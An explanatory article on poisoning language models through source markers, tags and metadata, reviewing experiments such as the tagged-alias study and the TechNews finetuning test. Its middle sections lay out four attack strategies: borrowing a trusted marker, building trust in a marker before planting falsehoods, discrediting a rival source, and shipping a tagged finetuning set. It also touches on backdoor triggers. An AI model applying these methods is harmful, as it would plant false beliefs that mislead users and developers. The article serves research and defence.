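# Data poisoning through source markers and other metadata

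## What metadata cues are and how text changes a model

Much of the text that language models learn from carries some sign of where it came from, such as a web address, a publisher's name, or a phrase like "according to the encyclopedia". Experiments suggest that these signs can, under some conditions, affect how much a model learns from the text they accompany. An attacker who plants false text in training data might therefore be able to make a model learn it more strongly by adding the right sign of origin.

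Two training documents might both contain the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and be identical except for a line at the top, which names an encyclopedia in one and an anonymous message board in the other. A human reader would probably discount the message board, but it is much less obvious that training gives that version less weight. Testing whether a model learns the false sentence equally well from both would require two copies of the model, each trained on one document, because a single model trained on both could not show which document it had learned the sentence from.

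### How training changes a model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. In training, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, the model works through real text, and at each position the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

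loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 1% after "The Eiffel Tower is in". With natural logarithms, the loss on that token is about 4.6. At 50% it would be about 0.7. The program averages the loss over a batch of text and uses the gradient of that loss to find which way to change each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) to lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. After one such gradient update, "Rome" is usually a little more likely to follow those words than before.

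Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous amount of text; Dolma, one open collection, holds three trillion tokens. Finetuning continues training the pretrained model on more text, usually a much smaller amount. Both can use the same loss, but a document in finetuning usually appears alongside much less other text, so results from finetuning may not hold in pretraining.

The formula has no term for truth. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the training algorithm has no means of enforcing correctness in what models generate, and the same is true of what models absorb. A false sentence produces the same kind of update as a true one. If anything, the false sentence incurs a larger loss, because a model that already places the tower in Paris gives "Rome" a low probability. The model is protected mostly by the many other documents that correctly place the tower in Paris.

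A source line can still matter under this formula, because the probability of "Rome" depends on all the tokens before it, including the line at the top of the document. The model can therefore lower its loss in at least two ways. It can make "Rome" more likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in" wherever those words appear, or only when a message-board line comes first. Either change would improve prediction on the training document, so we can't tell from the loss on that document which one the model made. The two changes lead to very different answers when a user later asks where the tower is.

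### Markers and the people who control them

A marker is any signal, attached to a text or written in it, that indicates or suggests where the text came from or how good it is. The encyclopedia line is a marker. A tag is a marker that consists of a short fixed string, often a random one with no meaning of its own. Random tags are useful in experiments because the model has no earlier associations with them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learing may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used tags of six random characters, so any difference in how the model treated the texts had to come from the experiment's own training. If the tag were the name of a real encyclopedia, the difference could also come from earlier training, in which the name appeared many times.

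Some markers come from the data pipeline. A crawler, the program that fetches web pages in bulk, records each page's address. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes snapshots of billions of pages, and most pretraining collections derive from it, so developers generally have the addresses. Standard training leaves them out and treats every document the same way. In metadata conditioning, developers add them back. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" above each document and computed the loss only on the document's own tokens. Their models therefore learned to predict text given an address, but were not trained to predict the address.

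Other markers are claims that an author writes into the text, such as "According to an encyclopedia, the Eiffel Tower is in Rome." Anyone can type this sentence, and it reaches the model as ordinary words whether or not any encyclopedia contains the claim.

The distinction matters because different people control the two kinds. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces who makes each decision on the way from a web page to a training set. Site owners decide whether strangers can post. Model developers, or suppliers such as Common Crawl, run the crawlers and the software that extracts text from pages. Developers choose the filters. An outsider who comments on someone else's page directly controls only the words of the comment.

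Such a commenter can write any source claim but cannot change the address that the crawler records, so a recorded address is harder to fake than a phrase. But the address identifies a page, which may have many authors, and a comment is recorded under the host's address because it appears on the host's page.

### Poisoning a model and internalising a text

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change what the model says or does. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), emphasizes access: the adversary "controls part of the training data". In model poisoning, the adversary instead tampers with the model or its training procedure. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction and notes that in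 data poisoning the victim trains the model with their own procedure. The attacker can therefore change the model only through ordinary gradient updates.

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights) on web text with small amounts of planted material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. The planted share ranged from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens. The models became clearly more likely to produce completions that favoured the promoted company, although later training on clean instructions and conversations weakened the effect, especially in the larger models. The experiment varied the amount and format of the planted text but not its apparent source, so it supports only the claim that poisoned text can change a model. It would take separate evidence to show that a marker can change how much a model absorbs,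 and further evidence to show that an attacker could exploit such a marker in a real training run.

A model absorbs, or internalises, a text when it treats the content as true in later answers to related questions, without the text in view. A model can repeat a sentence without doing this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a false sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, a model that has internalised the sentence would suggest travelling to Rome. A model that has only memorised it might complete the sentence when prompted but still give directions to Paris.

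Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this notion is informal. They measure it by asking models questions and counting correct answers. Training loss can't replace this measurement, because in their experiments the loss was essentially identical for statements under two different tags, even though the models later used the statements to different degrees. The Eiffel Tower question concerns the internalisation gap, which is the difference in how often a model adopts the same kind of claim when only the marker changes.

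### Training on a text and reading it in a prompt

The false sentence can also appear in a model's prompt, the text that a user or an application supplies when asking for an answer. The prompt changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values that the network computes while processing that context. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the weights do not change.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that the behaviour differs too. They placed false facts in a labelled slot in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger score such answers as failures to internalise the fact, and by their count the unmodified model succeeded on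 only 9% of simple questions about the facts. For comparison, they used synthetic document finetuning, training separate copies of the model on 10,000 generated documents each that presented a single false fact as true. Those copies tended to assert the fact as their own knowledge.

Training can change how a model uses a label in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also finetuned one model on documents about thousands of different false facts, each preceded by its fact in the labelled slot. They then put facts absent from the training data into the slot. With ten thousand training facts, the success rate on simple questions rose to 86%. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave way more readily under challenge than the separately finetuned copies did. An experiment that includes a label in the prompt therefore cannot show how much the model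 learned from labelled documents during training without further checks.

### Four effects of a marker

Much of the confusion about source markers comes from running together four effects that occur at different points in a model's life.

A source marker in a prompt can influence the model that reads it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studied how models choose between conflicting claims and found that all the tested models preferred information with a named source to information without one. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark, gives models documents labelled with real or supposed web addresses, warns them to discard the less trustworthy ones, and measures whether they do. Such results concern how models use a source label in the prompt, which need not involve any learning from the document.

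A marker can help a text pass a quality filter. Before training, developers run classifiers that score each document, and Jurafsky and Martin note that these often favour material resembling Wikipedia, books and particular websites. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues studied also includes blocklists of web addresses. A text that looks like an encyclopedia entry, or that sits at an acceptable address, may therefore be more likely to enter the training data. The marker then affects the filter and need not influence the model directly. This could easily mislead someone observing a real training run, because if more copies of a falsehood that appears well sourced survive filtering, the model may learn it better even though it learns no more from each copy.

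A marker can act as a backdoor trigger, a string that switches on a trained-in behaviour only when it appears in the prompt. Fendley and colleagues describe early attacks in which the attacker inserted a string such as "cf" into some training examples and changed their labels. The trained model then misclassified inputs containing the string but behaved normally on other inputs.

Finally, a marker can change how much the model learns from the text it accompanies. The marker acts during training, so the user who later asks about the Eiffel Tower need not type anything unusual. Fendley and colleagues allow for such an attack in their taxonomy, observing that an attacker may mark the training data and leave the test inputs unchanged. One way to distinguish this from a backdoor is to ask the question with no marker in the prompt. If the model answers "Rome" only when the message-board line comes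 first, it has learned something about message boards, but if it gives that answer with or without the line, it has internalised the claim.

Only this last effect would make the two Eiffel Tower documents differ in how well they plant a false belief, and the evidence for it is mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found small but statistically significant differences, which they attribute to implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training had made the model learn more from later texts under one tag than under another. They name their use of artificial datasets as a limitation. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested for a similar effect in realistic documents. An AI model revised synthetic training documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented but believable, or absent, with as little other change as possible. None of these revisions strongly affected how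 well models learned the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but that revision changed far more of the text and often made the documents more generic.

These findings can both be right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained the model on data in which one tag marked statements consistent with the rest of the data and the other marked inconsistent ones, so the model could learn which tag was reliable. The revised documents relied on whatever associations the model already had with famous institutions, which may never have led it to learn more from one source than from another.

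## What an attacker could do with a source marker

A source marker is useful to an attacker only if it changes how much the model learns from the text that carries it. Some markers may already have this effect after ordinary pretraining, in which case the attacker only has to place false text under one of them. Otherwise the attacker has to create the effect. They could give a new marker a record of accuracy, give a rival's marker a record of errors, or supply a finetuning set that contains marked claims along with evidence that makes the marker look reliable.

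All four attacks are inferences from experiments on how models learn from labelled text. The closest general description of the threat is in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda that builds on the work of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. It discusses whether attackers could exploit out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training data that do not appear in the prompt. In one example, an attacker plants the sentence "Pangolin cannot solve arithmetic problems" to make a model playing an assistant called Pangolin fail at arithmetic. The agenda leaves open whether such attacks would work, and its examples do not involve source markers.

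### Borrowing a marker that the model already favours

The simplest attack is to make false text appear to come from a source that the model readily learns from. An attacker needs no special access to name that source in the text, but needs a way to write on the source's own pages to have its address recorded with the text.

Graf and colleagues describe the closest published attack, which they call third-party content injection, in which an outsider adds text to other people's web pages. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, point to a related weakness in collections built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, where a short-lived edit can end up in a permanent copy. Both attacks use the host's page to get text into the training data. Neither depends on the further assumption that a model might learn the text better because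 of the host's name.

The attacker would have to know whether the marker reaches the model. An attribution written into the text normally does, but an address recorded as metadata usually does not, in which case it may only help the text pass a filter.

An attacker would also have to know which markers make the model learn more from a document during training, which is hard to find out from outside. Anyone can test which sources a model trusts in a prompt. *The SMeL Test* found that different model families ranked unreliable sources in roughly the same order, with Reddit trusted most and 4chan and sources labelled "Unknown" trusted least. But a model could rank sources this way in a prompt and still have learned equally well from all of them. In *Believe It or Not*, adding famous institutions to training documents made little difference, which suggests that the prompt ranking could mislead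 an attacker.

Metadata in pretraining also creates a risk that requires no poisoning, because an attacker can exploit it through the prompt. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), which compares several kinds of metadata, warns that models trained with this context are easier to steer, including towards untruthful content.

### Building up a marker and then misusing it

An attacker without a suitable marker to borrow could create one, publish accurate text under it until the model had learned to rely on it, and then use it for false text. The attacker would need to control the marker for a long period and get both kinds of text into training. They would also need to know which accurate statements the rest of the training data supports, because the model can learn that the marker is reliable only from those statements. Finally, the model must apply what it has learned about the marker to new claims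 that no other document confirms.

Some evidence suggests that models can do this last part. *Taken out of context* (2023) finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions with no source, each matching one of the two accounts. The experimenters varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

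| How often the unlabelled descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's account of the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model therefore followed the more reliable source even when that source had been wrong a quarter of the time. If this held in real training, an attacker's marker could work even if some of the text carrying it was wrong.

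There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold so neatly. The finetuning set was small and artificial, and the test only required the model to recall a description, such as what TechNews said about a chatbot, which is much less than internalising it. When the experimenters tried to get the model to behave as the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive.

The attacker may not need to make the accurate text come first in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found effects just as strong when they mixed all the data into a single finetuning stage, although they consider that version harder to interpret. No one knows how much accurate text a marker would need in pretraining, where trillions of other tokens would dilute it.

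### Discrediting a rival source

A model that can learn to rely on a source marker can presumably also learn to discount one. An attacker could attribute false statements to a rival newspaper that many other documents contradict, so that the model learns to associate the newspaper's name with disagreement with the rest of the data. The attacker would need only written attributions to do this. Alternatively, the attacker could publish many texts elsewhere that contradict the newspaper's accurate reports, without using its name.

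An attacker trying to discredit a rival source needs to know roughly how much genuine text carries its marker, because the planted errors have to outweigh that text. A small local newspaper would be easier to discredit than a famous encyclopedia, which other sites copy and quote constantly.

The TechNews experiment is also relevant, because BusinessNews was wrong whenever TechNews was right. But BusinessNews was wrong much more often than an attacker could easily make a real newspaper seem. It was right about only one chatbot in ten in the 90% condition, and one in four in the 75% condition. An attacker who raised a real newspaper's apparent error rate from 2% to 5% would be relying on a much weaker signal.

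A successful attack would make the model learn less from the rival's later reports, without planting any particular falsehood. The model could then learn someone else's version of events instead.

### Supplying the claims together with the evidence for them

An attacker has the most control when a developer finetunes a model on a dataset that the attacker wrote. This is conceivable because many datasets are public. Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The attacker's dataset would contain claims marked with a tag and, as separate items, questions with answers that agree with those claims. In training, the tag would then look like a sign of reliable information.

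The first stage of the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues contains these elements, though they designed it to study learning, not to model an attack. An attacker would have to know roughly what kinds of questions users will ask. They would also have to know something about the model, such as its size, because the effect became noticeable only in models with about one billion parameters or more.

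An attacker who writes the whole dataset can teach false claims without a tag, simply by including questions with false answers. A tag would help if the developer checks the answers, because the attacker could include the false claims but no questions about them, and every answer in the dataset would be correct. It would also help if tagged text from somewhere else enters the model's training later, but then the attacker needs a second way to get text into the training data.

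He et al. are generally sceptical that attackers would have this kind of access. They argue that research on poisoning often assumes it without justification, that users usually collect their own finetuning data, and that small datasets are easier to check. A random string in front of hundreds of statements would also be fairly easy to notice.

### Errors that corroborate one another

The same learning could go wrong without an attacker. In their impact statement, Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "consistent-seeming support" from widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings might poison a model, intentionally or accidentally. They raise the same worry about common societal biases.

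The warning follows because "reliable" in their experiment meant only "consistent with the rest of the data". The statements were about made-up aliases for famous people, so the experimenters decided which ones were consistent, and no outside fact could confirm or refute them. A model trained this way learns which text helps predict other text. Text from accurate sources usually does, but so does a popular error.

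Suppose that hundreds of health blogs repeat the false claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, and that quiz sites give the same answer. The model may learn the claim simply because it occurs so often, which requires no marker. It may also learn that text in the style of these blogs tends to agree with other text. The style would then act as an accidental source marker, and the model would learn a new false claim from one of these blogs better than from an unfamiliar kind of page, even if nobody else repeated the claim.

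Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest this as a possible implication, but their experiments did not include real conspiracy theories or misconceptions. In real data, textbooks and encyclopedias also contradict the ten-percent claim, which would make a model less likely to learn it. The researchers also suggest that developers might deliberately teach a model which sources are reliable, which could help against misinformation.

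Accidental poisoning also shows that an attacker must build up a marker with text that agrees with the rest of the training data. Accurate text is useful mainly because pages outside the attacker's control are likely to confirm it, so popular misconceptions could also work.

### How the attacks fit the standard description of poisoning

Fendley and colleagues describe any poisoning attack with four specifications. The poison set is the data the attacker chooses. The trigger function is the change the attacker makes to that data, such as inserting a word. The poison behaviour is the change in output the attacker wants. Deployment covers whether the attacker tampers with the data or the training procedure, and whether the trigger must also appear when the model is in use.

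In the attacks described here, the marker is the trigger during training. After training, the attacker leaves the user's question unchanged, which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger. All four attacks are data poisoning because the developer trains the model in the usual way.

| Attack | Poison set | Marker in training | Behaviour sought | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow a marker | False texts | One the model already favours | Asserts the false claims | Ability to imitate the source or write on its pages |
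| Build up a marker | Accurate texts, then false ones | A new one | Asserts the false claims | Control of a source over time |
| Discredit a rival | Errors in the rival's name, or contradictions of its reports | The rival's | Learns less from the rival's accurate reports | Ability to imitate the rival or publish widely |
| Supply a finetuning set | Tagged claims and questions that agree with them | A new tag | Asserts other claims with the same tag | Control of most or all of a dataset |

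Some of these attacks could be hard to spot. Fendley and colleagues call an attack "clean label" if a human checker would judge every item the attacker altered to be correctly labelled. The preparatory text in the build-up attack would pass a similar test, because all of it is true. A reviewer could object only to the false text that comes later, and by then the marker might already have a good record.

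Another of their measures is persistence, or how well an attack survives further training. He and colleagues regard persistence as a serious obstacle for poisoning in general, because an attacker who reaches one stage of training rarely controls the next. Training on human preferences, for example, can dilute what an attacker planted during instruction tuning. If an attack builds up a marker, later training could weaken the model's reliance on the marker before the false text arrives, or weaken the false claims afterwards.

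### Measuring what the marker added

If a model repeats a false claim that carried a marker, the marker may have had nothing to do with it. To find out, an experimenter can measure the internalisation gap:

gap = share of claims adopted with the marker − share adopted for the same text with a neutral marker

As with the two Eiffel Tower documents, this takes two copies of the model. Here, both are trained on the same texts in the same order and questioned with no marker in the prompt. The neutral marker should be one the model has not learned to associate with reliable or unreliable text, such as a new random tag of similar length.

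Suppose the documents contain 100 false claims. If the model adopts 45 of them when the documents carry the source marker and 30 when they carry a neutral one, the gap is 15 percentage points. If it adopts 90 either way, the gap is zero, which means the poisoning worked but the marker added nothing. A report that gave only the figure for marked text would make the second case look like stronger evidence for a marker attack.

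A third copy, trained on none of the documents, would show how many of the claims the model asserts without having seen them. If that number is 5, in the first case the text accounts for 25 of the adopted claims and the marker for another 15.

The first result, a gap of 15 points from 100 claims, is uncertain. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. Repeating the experiment with new tags and new training runs would give a more reliable estimate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this in their main experiment, using 20 random seeds, each with its own tags. In the second result, the marker could have added at most 10 points, because the neutral text already succeeded 90% of the time. Using fewer documents per claim would leave more room for a difference to appear.

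The 90% case may also be close to an attacker's real situation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting false claims may take a different number, but if plain text works with so few documents, an attacker has little reason to spend months building up a marker.

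Krasheninnikov and colleagues mostly compare a tag with a good record to one with a bad record, so a difference could mean that the good tag helped or that the bad one hurt. They also tried a tag that the model had never seen. When they trained the model in two stages, it did better with the new tag than with the good one on questions that asked directly whom an alias stood for. In that test, an attacker who had built up a good record for a tag would have done better to use a new one. They could not explain this result, and it reversed when they trained on all the data in one stage. The TechNews experiment had no neutral source, so it cannot show whether TechNews gained or BusinessNews lost.

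For an attack that tries to create a preference, the experimenter should also measure the gap in a model that never saw the preparatory text. Otherwise, a tag that worked well from the start could be mistaken for a successful attack. To test whether an attacker had discredited a rival, the experimenter would use the rival's new, accurate claims, and a successful attack would reduce the gap.

A developer could run a version of this test in an actual training run. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* recommends planting harmless false material in pretraining data to see whether the model learns it. With only one model to train, the developer could not test the same claim with both markers, but could randomly assign one of the two markers to each claim and compare the two groups of claims.

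## The experiment in which models learned to favour tagged text

An attacker who builds trust in a new marker, or discredits someone else's, needs the model to learn from its training data which markers go with useful text. Finetuning experiments with random tags are the most direct evidence that models can learn this. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) described the first version, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues published a revised one in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

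### Famous people under aliases

The experiment needed facts that the model could not have learned in pretraining. The researchers took a database of notable people, picked the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers, and gave each person an alias of five random characters. They wrote six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality, using the alias instead of the name. For example, if Cleopatra's alias were "xyz" (shortened here), the answer to "When was xyz born?" would be "1st century B.C."

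A definition links an alias to a name. It consists of a tag, the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. The researchers avoided the word "define" because the model had already learned during pretraining how definitions work.

The researchers gave dates before 1900 as centuries and dates from 1900 to 1999 as decades, which left the model with more to gain from the definitions. Exact dates would have spoiled the test, because a question and its answer could then identify a person almost as well as a definition. For example, Alexander the Great is the only well-known person born on 20 July 356 BC.

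Each definition and each question-answer pair was a separate training example. The model never had a definition in its context while learning an answer, so it could use the definition only by storing it in its weights.

### The two stages

In stage 1, definitions that opened with one tag, called the reliable tag here, always agreed with the question-answer pairs about the same alias, while definitions that opened with another, the unreliable tag, always disagreed with them. The alias xyz appeared in six training examples: a definition that opened with the reliable tag and correctly named Cleopatra, and five question-answer pairs about her. The researchers kept a sixth question for testing. The definition of another alias, abc, opened with the unreliable tag and named Socrates, but the answers about abc described someone who lived in the UK.

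The researchers finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 14,000 question-answer pairs and 2,000 definitions, making 20 passes through the data.

Stage 2 uses new people and contains only definitions. One defines bgn as Charles Darwin, under the reliable tag, and another defines qwe as Marie Curie, under the unreliable tag. The researchers treated both definitions as correct when they later scored the model's answers. The training data contain no questions about bgn or qwe, so the only indication of which definition to rely on is each tag's track record in stage 1.

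| Stage | Group | People | Definitions | Question-answer pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag | 1,000 | All agree with the answers | Five each, with the alias |
| 1 | Unreliable tag | 1,000 | All name someone else | Five each, with the alias |
| 1 | No definition | 400 | None | Five each, with the alias |
| 1 | Real names | 400 | None | Five each, with the real name |
| 2 | Reliable tag | 320 | All correct | None |
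| 2 | Unreliable tag | 320 | All correct | None |

The stage 2 figures come from the published version; the 2023 version had 400 people under each tag. The remaining people in stage 2 served as comparison groups. Some had aliases with no definition, and in the published version others had definitions under a tag that was absent from the model's earlier training data.

### What the model answered

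The researchers used two tests and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. In the attribute test, they asked the same kinds of questions as in the training data, such as when bgn was born. In the naming test, they asked directly who an alias was, using four wordings that did not appear in training, such as "What is the name of bgn?"

After stage 1, the model scored higher on aliases with correct definitions than on aliases with none, so it was using the definitions. It scored slightly lower on aliases with wrong definitions than on those with none. It had therefore internalised some of the false definitions, even though five training answers contradicted each one and the tag in front had never introduced a correct definition. On the naming test, the model never inferred from the answers alone whom a wrongly defined alias really stood for.

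The main result is that, after stage 2, the model did better on aliases such as bgn than on aliases such as qwe in both tests. The scores are averages over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of people into groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot the scores as curves and don't give the exact gaps, but they report that the gap was substantially larger on the naming test.

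Part of the reason is probably that the attribute test is noisier. To say when bgn was born, the model has to connect bgn with Darwin and then recall Darwin's century. It can also guess some attributes, whereas it has almost no chance of guessing one name out of thousands. Half of the people are men, so a model that knows nothing about an alias can get the gender right about half the time, which alone gives it a score of about 8% on the six questions.

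The attribute test is closer to what an attacker wants, because the model has to apply the planted claim to another question, as it would if asked for directions to the Eiffel Tower. The tag made a larger difference on the naming test, which is less demanding because the model mostly has to repeat the claim in a new form.

### Why the equal training losses matter

Training losses within each stage were equal for the two tags. The model had learned to predict "Curie" after the unreliable tag and "qwe" about as well as it had learned to predict "Darwin" after the reliable tag and "bgn". This counts against the explanation that it memorised fewer of the definitions under the unreliable tag. The difference appeared when a question mentioned the alias without its tag.

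This also means a developer could not find the effect by watching the training loss. In stage 1, the two groups did differ in their loss on held-out questions, but a developer could measure that only by writing questions about the planted claims, which requires knowing which claims an attacker planted.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which each definition appeared immediately before its question, in the same context. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, and it did the same with new aliases. This is ordinary use of a prompt, but the test questions in the main experiment contained no definitions or tags, so the model could not have been choosing between sources as it read them.

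### How good the tag's record has to be

A real source is rarely always right or always wrong. The researchers therefore varied the reliability of the tags in stage 1:

α = share of definitions under the reliable tag that are correct = share of definitions under the unreliable tag that are wrong

At α = 0.5, half the definitions under each tag were correct, so neither tag indicated whether a definition was correct. The model treated definitions the same way under either tag, and internalised the correct ones more than the wrong ones. As α rose, the model increasingly treated definitions differently depending on their tag.

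At α = 0.95, the model internalised wrong definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than correct definitions under the mostly unreliable one. Only one definition in 20 under the mostly reliable tag was false, and the model still tended to adopt it. This is the closest the experiment comes to an attacker who publishes accurate text for a long time and then adds a few lies.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the contrary evidence was weak because the researchers deliberately made the answers vague. An alias whose answers mention Europe and the 19th century could be any of hundreds of people, whereas a false claim about a well-documented subject would face much more specific contrary evidence. Second, the researchers changed the two tags together, so they did not test what happens when one source, such as a newspaper, starts making slightly more errors while the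 others keep their ordinary records.

### Where the tag stands in the sentence

Word order made a large difference. The standard order was tag, alias, name, and the researchers also tried the other five. On the naming test, the tag had an effect only when the name came last. When the name came before the alias, as in "Cleopatra xyz", even the difference between correct and wrong definitions in stage 1 mostly disappeared. This fits the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model that has learned to produce "xyz" after "Cleopatra" may still fail to produce "Cleopatra" when asked about xyz.

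When the tag came last, after the alias and the name, the model could learn the link, but the tag came too late to help predict the name. In this order, the naming test showed no significant effect of the tag, and the attribute test showed a weaker effect than in the standard order. If this holds for longer documents, a source line at the top would matter more than a credit at the bottom. This is a guess, because the definitions were only a few words long.

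Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that the experiment also worked when the tag was followed by a full sentence, "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra," instead of the terse format.

### What the developer's choices change

Model size mattered more when the task was harder. The researchers built a second dataset from about 6,900 books, films and other creative works, with four questions about each. They found the effect on the famous people in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B, but on the creative works only in the largest GPT-Neo model. Pythia-2.8B showed it on both datasets, though the gap on attribute questions looked smaller for creative works. The trend suggests that larger models would respond more strongly to a tag, but the models tested are small by current standards, and it is risky to extrapolate from a few billion parameters to a modern commercial system.

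Batch size, the number of training examples behind each update, had the opposite effect. The main experiment used batches of 256. In training runs that combined both stages, the effect weakened as batches grew and nearly vanished at 16,000 examples, almost the whole dataset. The model also did worse on everything at that size, so the loss of the effect may only reflect poorer learning. In the smaller Pythia-1B, the effect again tended to weaken with larger batches, but it may also have begun to weaken at a batch size as small as 32. Large pretraining runs use big batches but also have vastly more data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of a batch's size from that of its share of the dataset.

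The amount of other evidence may matter more to an attacker than either of these. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on a toy task in which each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99. Each question listed eight numbers and asked whether the alias's number was among them. With 12 training questions per alias, definitions helped and the tag had a weak but highly significant effect over 50 runs. With more questions per alias, the model easily reached 99% accuracy on new questions about those aliases, and definitions stopped making a difference in either stage.

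The model in that case had learned what it needed from the questions, so distinguishing good definitions from bad ones would not have helped it. Something similar could happen on subjects that real training data cover thoroughly. A marker would then be most useful to an attacker on obscure subjects, where a single document might be the model's only source. False text without a marker is also likely to work best on those subjects.

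### How far the result extends

The model in the toy task had no pretraining, so the effect does not depend on anything learned from human language. The researchers also found the effect in an image model trained on grids of handwritten digits, where a pattern of black and white squares along the top edge served as the tag. If the data contained at least 50 pairs of grids and definitions, the model did much better on new grids defined under the reliable pattern than on those defined under the unreliable one, and the gap grew with more pairs.

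These results make it unlikely that the effect is specific to Pythia or to questions about famous people. However, the experiments resemble a real training run no more than the original did, because each dataset contains the same clean contrast between two tags.

The evidence from T5-3B, an encoder-decoder model, is weaker than the paper suggests. The main text counts this result as a successful replication, but in the appendix the researchers report that something like the effect appeared in joint training while accuracy was falling, and they write that it is not clear what was going on. In two-stage training on creative works, neither the difference in stage 1 nor the effect of the tag in stage 2 seemed to be present.

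### The tag that the model had never met

Definitions under a tag the model had never seen could have shown whether it favoured the reliable tag or discounted the unreliable one, but the naming results were mixed. The new tag produced better results than the reliable one in two-stage training and worse results in joint training. The unreliable tag produced the worst results in the two-stage runs.

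The new tag was also less familiar than the reliable one. By the start of stage 2, the model had processed each definition under the old tags 20 times but had never processed the new tag. It might learn more from an example that opens with an unfamiliar string, regardless of the tag's reliability. In joint training every tag is present from the beginning, so none would have this advantage, which would explain why the order reversed. This is only a conjecture, and joint training also allows the definitions of all the groups to influence one another.

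A fairer neutral tag would appear in stage 1 as often as the other two and be right half the time. All three would then be equally familiar to the model at the start of stage 2 and differ only in reliability. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, one two-stage run takes about six hours on a single data-centre processor, so 20 runs would take about 120 hours.

### Favouring one tag or discounting the other

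The answer changes which of the four attacks the experiment supports.

| Attack | If models favour reliable markers | If models only discount unreliable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow a marker | The model learns false text better than it would without the marker | The marker helps only if the text would otherwise carry a distrusted one |
| Build up a marker | Accurate text gives the marker an advantage | A new marker would do as well |
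| Discredit a rival | The rival loses whatever advantage it had | The model learns less from the rival than from an unknown source |
| Supply a finetuning set | The tag strengthens the attacker's claims | The tag can only weaken claims that the attacker wants the model to ignore |

The joint training result supports the favouring account, as does the fact that models keep favouring a tag with a few errors in its record. The two-stage naming result supports the discounting account. Both accounts could be true, with the balance depending on how training is arranged. Real pretraining mixes sources together, so it is more like joint training, but a model that is later finetuned is trained on new data in stages.

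The evidence so far most consistently supports the attack of discrediting a rival. The model internalised less of the text with the unreliable tag than of the text with the reliable tag in both arrangements, and less than of the text with the new tag when the researchers trained it in stages. However, the experiment is least realistic for this attack, because text with the unreliable tag was always false in the main version. Even then, the model internalised some of it.

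If the two-stage result holds, building up a marker seems not worth much effort by comparison. The attack would then make sense only if the model already gave less weight to unknown sources. The experiment did not test this, because its new tag had no associations. An unfamiliar website might not be neutral, since a pretrained model could associate its style or address with low-quality text.

### Replications and later work

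In a July 2024 summary of their work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask how general the effect is and whether it can be distinguished precisely from more "mundane" forms of generalisation. The ICML paper lists as limitations its informal notion of internalisation, its toy data and the lack of a conclusive explanation for the effect. The researchers say an important next step is to reproduce the effect with the kind of data that real models train on.

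No other group appears to have published a rerun of the two-stage experiment, although the code is public. The closest separate test is still the TechNews experiment in *Taken out of context*. It supports the general idea with a much larger model and named sources, but the attempts to make the model act on a description were inconclusive.

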